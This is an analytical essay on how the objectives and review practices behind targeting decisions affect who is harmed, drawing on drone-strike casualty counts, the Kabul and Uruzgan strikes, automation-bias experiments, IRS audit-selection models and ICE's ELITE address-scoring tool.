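Such a rule also hides changes in targeting accuracy. Suppose strikes kill 100 unidentified men, 40 of them bystanders, and someone later clears one bystander in ten. The official count is four dead civilians. If 80 of the next 100 men killed are bystanders, the count for those strikes is eight, and officials can still say that more than 90 percent of the dead were militants. But if the targeting stays the same and reporters reach enough villages to clear half of the 40 bystanders, the count is 20, five times as high as before, only because the reporting improved. A commander who judged the program by this count would have little reason to fix the targeting and might resent the reporters.

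The Obama administration eventually disputed the 2012 account. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence published totals for 473 strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015, with 64 to 116 noncombatants among the dead. The Director also denied that the government counted all military-age males near a target as combatants. Outside groups had counted about 200 to 900 civilian deaths. The government said it had intelligence that those groups lacked, and that militants spread false reports. Its denial rules out an automatic rule but does not explain how much evidence an analyst needed before calling an unidentified dead man a militant, so nobody can check the totals.

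In October 2015 The Intercept published leaked military slides on Operation Haymaker, an American campaign against militants in the mountains of northeastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, the campaign's air strikes killed more than 200 people, of whom no more than 35 were the intended targets. During one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets. According to the source of the leak, the military labeled people it had killed but not targeted "enemy killed in action" unless evidence later showed that they were not. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the details of classified reports.

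The figures in the slides show that most of the dead were people the planners had not selected. They do not show that nine in ten were civilians, as many readers concluded, because a commander's companions may well be fighters, and attacking them could be lawful. If the source was right about the labels, the military was classifying most of the people it killed by presumption, and its own records could not show how often the presumption was wrong.

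Women and children did not always get the benefit of the doubt. After an American strike at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, an analyst wrote in a secure chat that "we just dropped on 50 women and children". Hathaway and Khan recount that when the strike became public two years later, US Central Command said it had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. Central Command did not class another 60 dead as civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. It called the strike lawful and any civilian deaths accidental.

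### Official counts and visits to the ground

The US military's reviews rarely corrected these errors, because they mostly used the same kind of video as the original estimates. In the 1,311 assessments, investigators visited a strike site once and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. A bomb that hit a street near Mosul University during Ramadan in 2016 killed five civilians and wounded four, including people under a tree, a tarpaulin and a shop awning. The military recorded only two injured civilians, both visible in the video from before the strike. It left out the other seven casualties, whom the camera had not shown.

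Footage from after a strike can also be too short to show the dead. In January 2017 a strike on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul killed 16 civilians. The military examined 82 seconds of video, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report. It admitted the deaths only in September 2020, after years of inquiries from the Times. Rescuers often wait before approaching the rubble, for fear of a second strike, so a short video is likely to end before anyone carries out a body. An analyst who worked on such footage told Khan that superiors who knew they had hit a bad target would often order the cameras pointed elsewhere.

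The types of case in the files also reflect what cameras can film. More than half of the credible cases involved one or two people who entered the camera's view after the weapon was on its way. These cases accounted for only 10 percent of the acknowledged casualties, and Hathaway and Khan note that they are the kind the military is most likely to identify for itself. At the sites Khan visited, most of the casualties came from strikes where the military had not detected civilians at all. Someone who had only the files could mistake bad timing for the main danger to civilians.

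Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, replied that investigators might be unable to reach sites in hostile territory. He said the military did its best in the circumstances and that its efforts were no less sincere because its counts differed from outside ones. That is a reasonable defense of the reviewers, but it does not make the counts more accurate. About 37 percent of the credible cases had begun with investigations on the ground by journalists or aid groups. In those cases the military's death tolls roughly matched the outside ones, so it could evidently produce a decent count when someone else had already done the fieldwork. The near-twofold undercount that Khan found was in the remaining cases.

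*The Uncounted* (2017), an earlier investigation by Khan and Anand Gopal, tried to measure how often strikes killed civilians, including strikes that nobody had reported. They visited all 103 strike sites they could find in parts of three Iraqi communities that the Islamic State had held, interviewed witnesses, compared satellite images and asked the coalition to check the locations against its records. They found that one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian. At the time, the coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157, so the rate they found was 31 times the official one.

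That ratio compares three populated places with a whole campaign, which included strikes on open desert, so it probably overstates the undercount for the whole war. Confusion between coalition and Iraqi aircraft could also have affected some cases, despite the checks. But for the true rate across all 14,000 strikes to be as low as the official one, almost every strike outside those three communities would have to have harmed no civilians, and the later records show that this is false. A Central Command spokesman told Khan and Gopal that the coalition was conducting one of the most precise air campaigns in military history. Precision in that sense means that bombs land where their operators aim them, as they did at Tokhar.

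The gap between Airwars' remote count and the official one also persisted. By June 2023, Airwars (2023) had tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the coalition's actions, while the coalition had admitted 1,437.

### The dispute over Israel's database

In Gaza, Israel went further than the United States and largely stopped checking who its strikes had killed. In earlier wars, its intelligence officers listened to bereaved relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. Sources told +972 that the military dropped this practice for junior targets, and that the air force reported only whether the building had been destroyed. The sources often did not know whether the target himself was dead. Eleven officers told the Times that even the military's later reviews rarely tried to count civilians, which made it almost impossible to judge the household model and discover, for example, that nine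 people had died where it predicted five.

Gaza's health ministry had counted 67,075 dead by 3 October 2025, according to *Human Toll in Gaza* (Crawford, 2025). Israel disputes the ministry's figures, which do not distinguish fighters from civilians. The count also omits some of the dead, such as the members of the Malaka family whose bodies never reached a hospital.

Much of the disagreement about the civilian share is therefore about how many of the adult men killed were civilians. The Nation's *Don't Believe the Conspiracies About the Gaza Death Toll* applied the ministry's breakdown by age and sex to the 36,906 deaths recorded by late May 2024 and found that around 60 percent were children, women or elderly people. If as many civilian men died as women, or about half of the men killed, the civilian share would be around 80 percent. That assumption is plausible for bombs that fall on family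 homes, but the ministry's data cannot confirm it.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported on an Israeli military intelligence database of more than 47,000 people whom the military considered members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters were 17 percent of the dead. The journalists concluded that the military's data implied that 83 percent of the dead were civilians.

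The military did not dispute the data when +972 and Local Call first asked about them. It later told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect, but did not specify which ones. Israeli leaders had publicly put the number of dead militants as high as 20,000. If that number and the ministry's total were both right, about 62 percent of the dead would be civilians.

The database is better evidence than the public claims because it ties each death to a name, but it may well miss some fighters. A recruit who joined during the war might not be listed, and a listed man's body might lie unidentified under a building. The 83 percent figure is therefore probably somewhat too high as the civilian share of the ministry's count, though civilian deaths missing from that count would raise the true share. It is also unclear whether everyone on the list belongs there, since Lavender's training data included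 civil defense workers.

The count of 8,900 dead fighters can be lower than earlier figures without anyone having tampered with the data, despite the objection in TechNews' *Understanding what the casualty rates in Gaza actually mean*, because the two kinds of figure measure different things. The 8,900 comes from a database of dead men whom intelligence staff could match to a file. The higher totals could include anyone whom a unit in the field had reported as a militant, and one intelligence source told the journalists that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". If relabeling the dead this way was common, Israel had arrived at much the same practice that American officials described in 2012, without a formal rule.

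The military has not explained how it reached its public totals, as an opinion piece in The Forward points out. In January 2025 it estimated that Hamas had up to 25,000 fighters in Gaza, the same number it had given for the start of the war, and it later said that the prewar estimate had been far too low. If the prewar estimate was far too low, the military did not have a reliable count of the group it was fighting, and subtracting dead fighters from total deaths cannot give a reliable count of civilians killed.

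Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* reports that Israeli officials also say civilian harm in Gaza is broadly in line with other recent wars, including the American-led campaign against the Islamic State, and that Hamas makes it unavoidable by hiding among civilians. The comparison with the American-led campaign depends heavily on which count it uses, since Airwars' figure for that campaign is almost six times the coalition's.

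## How watching longer and human review can fail to correct an error

After a wrongful strike, militaries usually promise to watch targets for longer or have more people review the evidence. Either can work, but people who already believe, wrongly, that a target is guilty may only become more certain of it.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and at least 170 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport. Over the next three days, intelligence reports warned commanders of more attacks by the local branch of the Islamic State, and many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan, as Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out.

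At a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021), General Kenneth McKenzie gave a timeline of what followed. On the morning of 29 August, up to six drones were watching a compound that analysts had linked to the Islamic State. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla pulled up, and the men in it collected a bag. Drones followed the car for the next eight hours. Late that morning, men unloaded bags and jugs at another compound, at about the time a report came in that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul. In the afternoon, men at the same compound loaded the car's trunk with what analysts took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometers from the airport, closer than it had been all day. Two minutes later, a drone hit it with a missile.

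The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for an American aid group. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that the house where the drones first spotted him was his boss's home, where he had gone to fetch a laptop. NZ Herald reports that the jugs and bags went to the aid group's office, though commanders did not know whose building it was. The supposed explosives were containers of water for his family. The strike killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

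The tip may have been right. Khan reports that attackers fired rockets at the airport the next day from a white Toyota about 200 meters from the house. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, said the military had no reason to doubt the intelligence. In remarks quoted by Janes, he said the failure was in linking it to one particular house and car.

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found no violation of the law of war and attributed the civilian casualties to execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. The New York Times obtained 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's own inquiry, which contain examples of this bias. Analysts decided that a package held explosives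 because of its "careful handling and size". They thought Ahmadi was taking an "erratic route" to avoid cameras, but he was driving colleagues to and from work. One official saw a man shut the gate behind the car and assumed he was part of the plot.

The same thing happened after the strike. Officials cited a large fireball as proof that the car had held explosives, but a propane tank most likely caused it. When security footage suggested that Ahmadi had been carrying water, a senior official told NPR (2021) that Central Command still considered the target legitimate. The official's only doubt was whether the driver had joined the plot willingly or been forced into it.

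The drones had watched the car for eight hours, but it had been in the courtyard for only two minutes, so almost none of the observation could have shown who else would be there. When Said's team reviewed the video, they found that a child was visible two minutes before the launch, though he told Stars and Stripes that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have to be looking for one. By nine seconds before the launch, four adults and two children were visible. The CIA also saw children on drone video moments before impact, but its warning did not reach the strike team in time.

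Said considered the mistake "not unreasonable" given what the team knew, although he accepted that the same intelligence could also be interpreted as innocent. *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021) reports that he stressed he had weeks to study data that the team had to judge in hours. McKenzie said both that the strike was not rushed and that there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both can be true because eight hours is a long time to watch one car but covers only one day. A week of video would have shown Ahmadi doing much the same on other workdays. The team may also have had more time than it used. One witness told Central Command's inquiry that new intelligence indicated the attack would come the next day instead, but the team was afraid of losing the car.

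### Five weak cues

McKenzie said that when analysts watch a target over a day, "you begin to build probabilities". Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do it. Analysts start with the odds that the driver is an attacker and update them for each new cue:

odds after the cue = odds before × P(cue | attacker) / P(cue | innocent driver).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the chance that this driver is an attacker starts at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Analysts then see five cues: he collects a bag, makes many stops, takes a roundabout route, loads containers carefully, and drives into a yard where someone quickly shuts the gate. If they treat each cue as three times as likely if he is an attacker, they multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and get odds of 243 to 99, a probability of 71 percent.

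But ordinary people do all of these things. If each cue is really only 1.1 times as likely in an attacker as in an ordinary person, the correct multiplier is 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, and the probability that the person is an attacker is 1.6 percent.

| Cues observed | Analysts' probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 8% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 71% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 2.6% |

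Longer observation makes the error worse because analysts apply the same mistaken ratio to each new cue. More video of Ahmadi's car on that day could not have corrected the ratio, which depends on how often innocent drivers do the same things. Analysts would have had to follow other cars, or the same car on other days, to find that out. McKenzie said the military had tracked nobody else as closely because it lacked the resources. It therefore had very little to compare the car's movements with.

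The calculation also assumes that the cues are independent. Ahmadi's stops, passengers and bags were all part of one job, so they should have counted as something closer to a single cue. Even if an attacker were three times as likely as someone else to show that cue, it would raise the probability only from 1 percent to 3.

If the house really had been an Islamic State base, a higher prior of 10 percent might be reasonable for a driver who stopped there. The five cues would then lead the analysts to estimate 96 percent, when the correct figure would be 15 percent.

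The threat to the airport is a better defense of the strike than the cues are. Suppose a second bomb would have killed as many people as the first, about 183, and that attacking the car would kill ten. Counting only lives, the strike would be justified if the chance that the driver was an attacker exceeded about 5 percent. That count favors the strike, because the military had already closed the airport gates and the law presumes that someone whose status is in doubt is a civilian. Even so, it would justify the strike if that chance were 71 percent but not if it were 1.6 percent. The threat lowered the probability the team needed, but it didn't make Ahmadi more likely to be an attacker. It may also have distorted how the team read the cues. Zenko said in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* that the warnings had primed everyone to look for another car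 bomb.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

The public record of an earlier strike in Afghanistan includes what a drone crew said while watching. US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province after American forces had tracked them for more than four hours, according to Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes the passengers as villagers, including students returning to university, men hoping to find work in Iran and people with medical appointments. The attack killed up to 23 of them and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

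A Predator crew in Nevada was filming the convoy for a special forces team in the village of Khod. The team's commander would decide whether to attack. Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video. They could type messages to the crew but could not speak to the team on the ground.

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the exchanges from the military's investigation. At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported a child beside one of the vehicles. The crew's camera operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When they reported two children, the pilot told the ground team about two "possible" children. Later the team's air controller asked how old they were. The crew guessed about 12 without consulting the screeners, and the controller replied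 that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The lead screener had also weakened the warning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), she told investigators that she changed "children" to "adolescents" after judging them to be between 7 and 13.

The crew interpreted almost everything as a sign of hostility. When they couldn't see weapons, they supposed that the men had hidden them under their clothes or left them in the vehicles. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the camera operator called it typical of the Taliban. While the convoy drove toward Khod, it seemed to them to be coming to attack, and when it turned west, they suspected it of trying to outflank the Americans. When an investigator later asked the controller whether the people in the convoy could have done anything to prevent the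 strike, he said they could have "travelled north."

If seeing a weapon is evidence that men are fighters, not seeing one must be evidence that they are not. Suppose a crew starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the men in a convoy are fighters, and would see weapons in 60 percent of fighters' convoys and 10 percent of civilian ones. Seeing a weapon should raise the probability to 86 percent, and seeing none should lower it to 31 percent. If the crew instead assumes that unseen weapons are hidden, its suspicion can only grow or stay the same.

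The screeners tried to correct the account of the convoy's route. At 7:10 the lead screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, then that they were too far from the Americans to be outflanking them. The crew dismissed this and never told the ground team. One of her analysts complained to investigators that the crew's "desire to engage targets gets in the way", but the pilot thought the cautious choice was the one that kept the soldiers on the ground safe.

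Other doubts were lost as information moved up the chain of command. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews believed Americans were already in a fight. They stopped firing only when they saw brightly colored clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The military's investigation concluded that the drone crew had ignored or downplayed information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force.

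Long observation failed in Iraq and Syria too. Airwars cites a 2016 strike in Raqqa that killed at least seven civilians. The strike went ahead after six hours of surveillance because analysts thought they saw weapons and tactical vests. These cases are public because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often long observation prevents a mistake. Senior officers say that drones have vastly improved their ability to tell friend from foe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*. They may well be right on average, but watching can prevent a mistake only if something the analysts see could change their minds.

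### Twenty seconds per name

Reviewers of software output often have far less time. One officer who used Lavender told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man, and handled dozens a day. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending eight hours on each name, as analysts did on Ahmadi, would take one person about 150 years.

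The check could catch very few errors. An officer would notice if Lavender had flagged a woman, but most of the mistaken targets that officers described were men, such as a namesake, a policeman, or a brother with a second-hand phone. If 10 of 100 names are wrong and two of those 10 belong to women, removing those two raises the accuracy of the list from 90 to about 92 percent.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Operators could still have had only seconds, because a commander who accepts one error in ten has little reason to require a longer check. But the 20-second figure is one officer's account of his own work, and others may have taken longer.

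### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers with more time might still not have overruled the machine, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers have studied this tendency, called automation bias, in laboratories for decades. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested it in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they did not know its opinions were random.

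| | Experiment 1 (university sample) | Experiment 2 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people's final answers were right less than half the time when the robot disagreed with them. Following random advice lowers accuracy because someone who is right 65 percent of the time will be right only 35 percent of the time after switching to the other answer. The robot's appearance mattered little, since people changed their answers in 65 percent of disagreements even when the machine showed its verdict only in a text box.

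A machine's agreement may be as dangerous as its disagreement. When the robot happened to agree with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, although its opinion contained no information. A high score could give the same false reassurance to an officer who already suspects a man.

The task was unlike real targeting, and the participants were not soldiers. They also could not tell how bad the robot was, because nobody told them which answers were correct. It makes sense to defer if you are barely half sure and believe your adviser is better at the task. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Their mistake was trusting it that much without evidence. Officers who never learn whom a strike killed are in a similar position.

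Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) used a larger sample, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those who knew the most.

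Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They had training in both warfare and AI, but this does not prove that the training caused the difference. The cadets were also volunteers who took a median of 12 minutes to complete a survey, without pressure from a commander to produce more targets.

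Incentives may matter as much as training. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no such bias in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work that resembled their jobs, which included all four that found none. This is encouraging for a careful intelligence unit, but less so for one whose superiors press them for more targets, because its experts have a reason not to check.

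A more accurate machine can also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Telling officers that Lavender was right nine times out of ten may therefore have made them worse at catching its mistakes.

Distrusting a machine can also cause deaths. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. Trust also depends on the kind of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, many participants refused to trust a robot's moral advice. People may not resist a suspicion score in the same way because it looks like a fact about the target, even though deciding to act on it is a moral choice.

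### Changes to the review

After Kabul, Said proposed a red team, a separate group that would argue against the identification. The idea is sensible, but neither he nor the Pentagon has published a test of whether it reduces wrongful strikes. In August 2022 the Pentagon announced a plan that included training on cognitive bias and a new system to reduce misidentification. Zenko told The Intercept that the military had heard similar recommendations after many earlier incidents.

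The Uruzgan strike is the closest thing to a test of dissent in a real operation. The screeners saw children and correctly judged that the convoy was leaving. Their objections failed because they had to go through the crew the screeners were contradicting. The lead screener also told investigators that it was not her job to second-guess commanders. A red team would need to have that job, a direct line to whoever approves the strike, and the power to delay the strike until its objections are answered. This would take time, which a unit facing a real car bomb may not have.

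Reviewers also need to be independent. Suppose two reviewers, each working alone, would catch half of all wrong identifications. Together they would miss 25 percent. If the second reviewer instead sees the first one's verdict and, like Holbrook's participants, gives way in two-thirds of disagreements, the pair would miss 42 percent, even though both had signed the file.

One way to keep reviewers' judgment independent is to make them think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. They suggest trying these measures in life-or-death decisions. But participants in their own study had as much time as they wanted to answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. Deciding first is probably not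 enough unless reviewers must also give a reason for changing their minds.

Airwars describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, that killed a child analysts had mistaken for "an unknown heavy object". Reviewers recognized a small person when they played the video on a 62-inch television. Simpler improvements, such as a larger screen or an analyst assigned only to look for civilians, might have helped before the strike. The Kabul footage, in which a child is visible, supports assigning such an analyst, though Said's reviewers already knew that children had died and had weeks to find them.

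An army could also test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding files on known civilians to their queue, while ruling out any strike on those people. A unit that approved most of those files would learn that its review was failing before it killed anyone.

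## The same shift in tax audits and immigration arrests

Tax records let researchers come close to choosing past targets again under a different rule, which no one can do for a war. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, selects most of its audits because it suspects an error, but it also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. From the random audits, researchers know what the agency would have found on returns it had no reason to suspect. They can rank the same returns by different objectives and compare whom each ranking selects and how much unpaid tax it finds. No army has published comparable data on the strikes it decided not to carry out.

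### The likeliest error and the largest

Imagine that an auditor has time for only one of these two returns:

| | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 90% | 40% |
| Unpaid tax if there is an error | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected unpaid tax | $900 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $23 | $370 |
| Expected tax per dollar spent | $39 | $22 |

An agency that ranks returns by the chance of an error will audit A. If it multiplies that chance by the amount at stake, it will audit B, which is worth almost nine times as much. If it then divides by the cost of the audit, A comes first again.

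Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, made this comparison with about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model could select 0.644 percent of taxpayers, the IRS's average audit rate, or about 1.1 million returns a year. Some models ranked returns by the probability that the taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and others by the expected amount of the understatement. The main models were random forests, the method the NSA used in SKYNET.

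| How the model ranked returns | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits that found little or nothing | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest error, random forest | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Likeliest error, simpler method like the IRS's own | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Largest expected amount, random forest | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| True amounts, if the IRS could know them | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

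The random forest that selected the returns most likely to contain errors was right in 96.5 percent of its audits. But it chose almost entirely people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody in the top fifth, even though random audits showed that both the error rate and the average amount unpaid were highest among top earners. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on high-income returns are harder to predict. If a model gives some middle-income returns a 95 percent chance of error and never gives a wealthy person's return more than 80 percent, its list will start with middle-income people even if the wealthy make more errors. This is the selection effect, since ranking by confidence favors people whose errors are easier to predict.

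Ranking tax returns by the expected amount of unpaid tax moved audits toward high earners and more than tripled the revenue. It also cost the IRS $420 million more, but the agency found about $17 in unpaid tax for each extra dollar it spent. The main drawback was for honest taxpayers, because the number of audits that found little or nothing rose from about 39,000 to 262,000 a year.

Black and colleagues also kept the original objective and added fairness rules. Requiring equal audit rates across income groups cut the random forest's revenue to $2.75 billion, and two other common rules cut it to less than $0.7 billion. A rule that audit rates must never fall as income rises reduced revenue by only $50 million, but revenue was still less than a third of what the new objective produced.

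The new objective helped less when the budget was fixed at $125 million. Ranking by expected amount used up the budget on a few expensive audits, which found only $2.2 billion. Ranking by tax found per dollar spent raised this to $21.1 billion, but then almost all the audits fell on people with low incomes, because auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes costs up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind of audit. Cost probably had a similar influence on the home strikes in Gaza.

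These are simulations, and the IRS keeps its own models secret. The simpler method, which resembles what the IRS has historically used, produced audit rates that generally rose with income. The agency's real audit rates spiked among the lowest earners, so other policies probably caused that spike.

### Wrongly claimed credits or unpaid tax

One such policy concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers and the largest cash-based safety-net program in the United States. The high audit rate for people who claim it dates from a 1997 deal in which Republicans in Congress agreed to preserve the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement.

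In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined 148 million returns for 2014, about 780,000 ordinary audits and the same kind of random audits. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although its selection process does not use race. The range is wide because the IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighborhoods, using one method that should understate the gap and another that should overstate it. They checked the direction of both errors against voter records from North Carolina, where people state their race when they register.

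Most of the gap came from audits of people claiming the EITC. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues ranked claimants by two objectives, auditing 1.45 percent of them each time. These rates use the method that understates the gap:

| How claimants were ranked | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
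| Predicted unpaid tax of every kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Mistakes about credits often involve children, because a child must live with the claimant for more than half the year. These mistakes were more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and few of them were Black. The IRS says its main program for auditing claimants looks for overclaimed credits. The close match between the first two rows is good evidence that looking for overclaimed credits produced much of the gap.

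Poor data widened the racial gap in audit rates. The gap would have been 1.1 percentage points if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed, but it was 1.75 when the agency relied on predictions. The birth certificates that the IRS uses to check claims were more likely to lack the father's details when the taxpayer was Black.

The racial gap and the income shift that Black and colleagues found have different causes. The racial gap depended on which kind of error the agency looked for. Elzayn and colleagues tested whether it came from looking for the largest overclaims instead of the most likely ones, and found evidence that it did not.

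Overclaimed credits are cheap to pursue. Auditing someone who claims the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) costs the IRS about $23, or about $370 if the return has substantial business income. Targeting total unpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits would raise the average cost of an audit roughly tenfold, from about $33 to $345, but it would also raise the average amount found by more than $4,000.

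The cheap audits also look more productive than they are. The IRS conducts most of them by mail and generally disallows the credit if the taxpayer doesn't reply. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75 percent of such audits went against the taxpayer because the mail was undeliverable or the reply was missing or insufficient. Some of those people were surely entitled to the credit. Treating a missing reply as proof of an invalid claim inflates the success rate, much as counting unidentified dead men as militants does. About two thirds of audits of EITC claimants take place before the refund is paid, so a family may have to wait for money it needs for rent, a harm that none of the rankings includes.

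According to Elzayn and colleagues, the IRS announced in 2023 that it would study whether it could do more of the business-income audits by mail. Doing so could make the better objective affordable, but the study itself does not change whom the agency audits. Elzayn and colleagues add that Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

### ELITE and its address score

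404 Media's *ELITE* describes software of the same name, made by the data company Palantir, that maps potential deportation targets for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), opens a dossier on each one and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses the tool to find places where many people it might detain could be living, according to the article, which draws on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony. By June 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE had a mapping app, possibly ELITE or a predecessor, with records on more than 700,000 people.

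404 Media later published a version of the manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Excerpts reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre give 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100 as example scores and explain that the score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. Address sources include the federal health department and the agency that handles applications for immigration benefits.

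The score measures how easily a person can be located, but doesn't account for the time of day. It does not measure whether someone is dangerous or whether ICE can legally deport them. A person who gave a current address to a health program last month would probably score higher than one who avoids the government. If ICE ranked people this way, it would tend to arrest those who deal openly with public agencies, and others might stop seeking services to avoid being found. In February 2026, a federal appeals court declined to stop the IRS from sharing taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities (Law360, 2026). If those addresses reach ELITE, filing a tax return could also make a person easier to find.

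The best evidence of how officers used the tool comes from a lawsuit over arrests in Oregon. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* recounts testimony that the app resembled Google Maps and marked people with an "immigration nexus". This term could mean any past contact with immigration authorities, even by someone who had since become a citizen. One officer said the app's leads were generally "not accurate".

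On 30 October 2025, ICE agents acting on "intelligence" from their Portland office watched an apartment complex in Woodburn. One agent called it "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration connection. The agents saw a man get into a white van, matched its plate to an owner on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving. During the operation, an officer photographed a woman known in court as M-J-M-A- and ran her face through another app, which returned only a "similar person". A second search returned a different person. ICE arrested her anyway and took her to a detention center in Washington state.

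### Did the score move arrests?

The documents show that ELITE has an address score, and the testimony shows that officers in Oregon used its map, but neither shows that officers chose an address because its score was high. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai concluded that the officers had targeted Woodburn and similar towns because many agricultural workers lived there, which they could have known without software.

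Arrest quotas are another explanation. In May 2025, White House adviser Stephen Miller and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem demanded 3,000 arrests a day, triple the previous number, according to Axios reporting collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An ICE agent testified in the Oregon case that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

Given the quota, the map may have mattered more than the score. If the scores were true probabilities and everyone was at home, a team visiting one person per address would need about eight visits to make eight arrests at a score of 98.95, and about ten at 77.25. Ranking by score would save about two visits, while an apartment complex with dozens of listed residents could fill the quota in one stop.

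ICE could settle the question with its own records. If it introduced ELITE in some offices before others, it could compare the offices' arrests before and after, including how many people arrested were on a target list and how many had criminal convictions. It would also need to know which addresses officers viewed and rejected.

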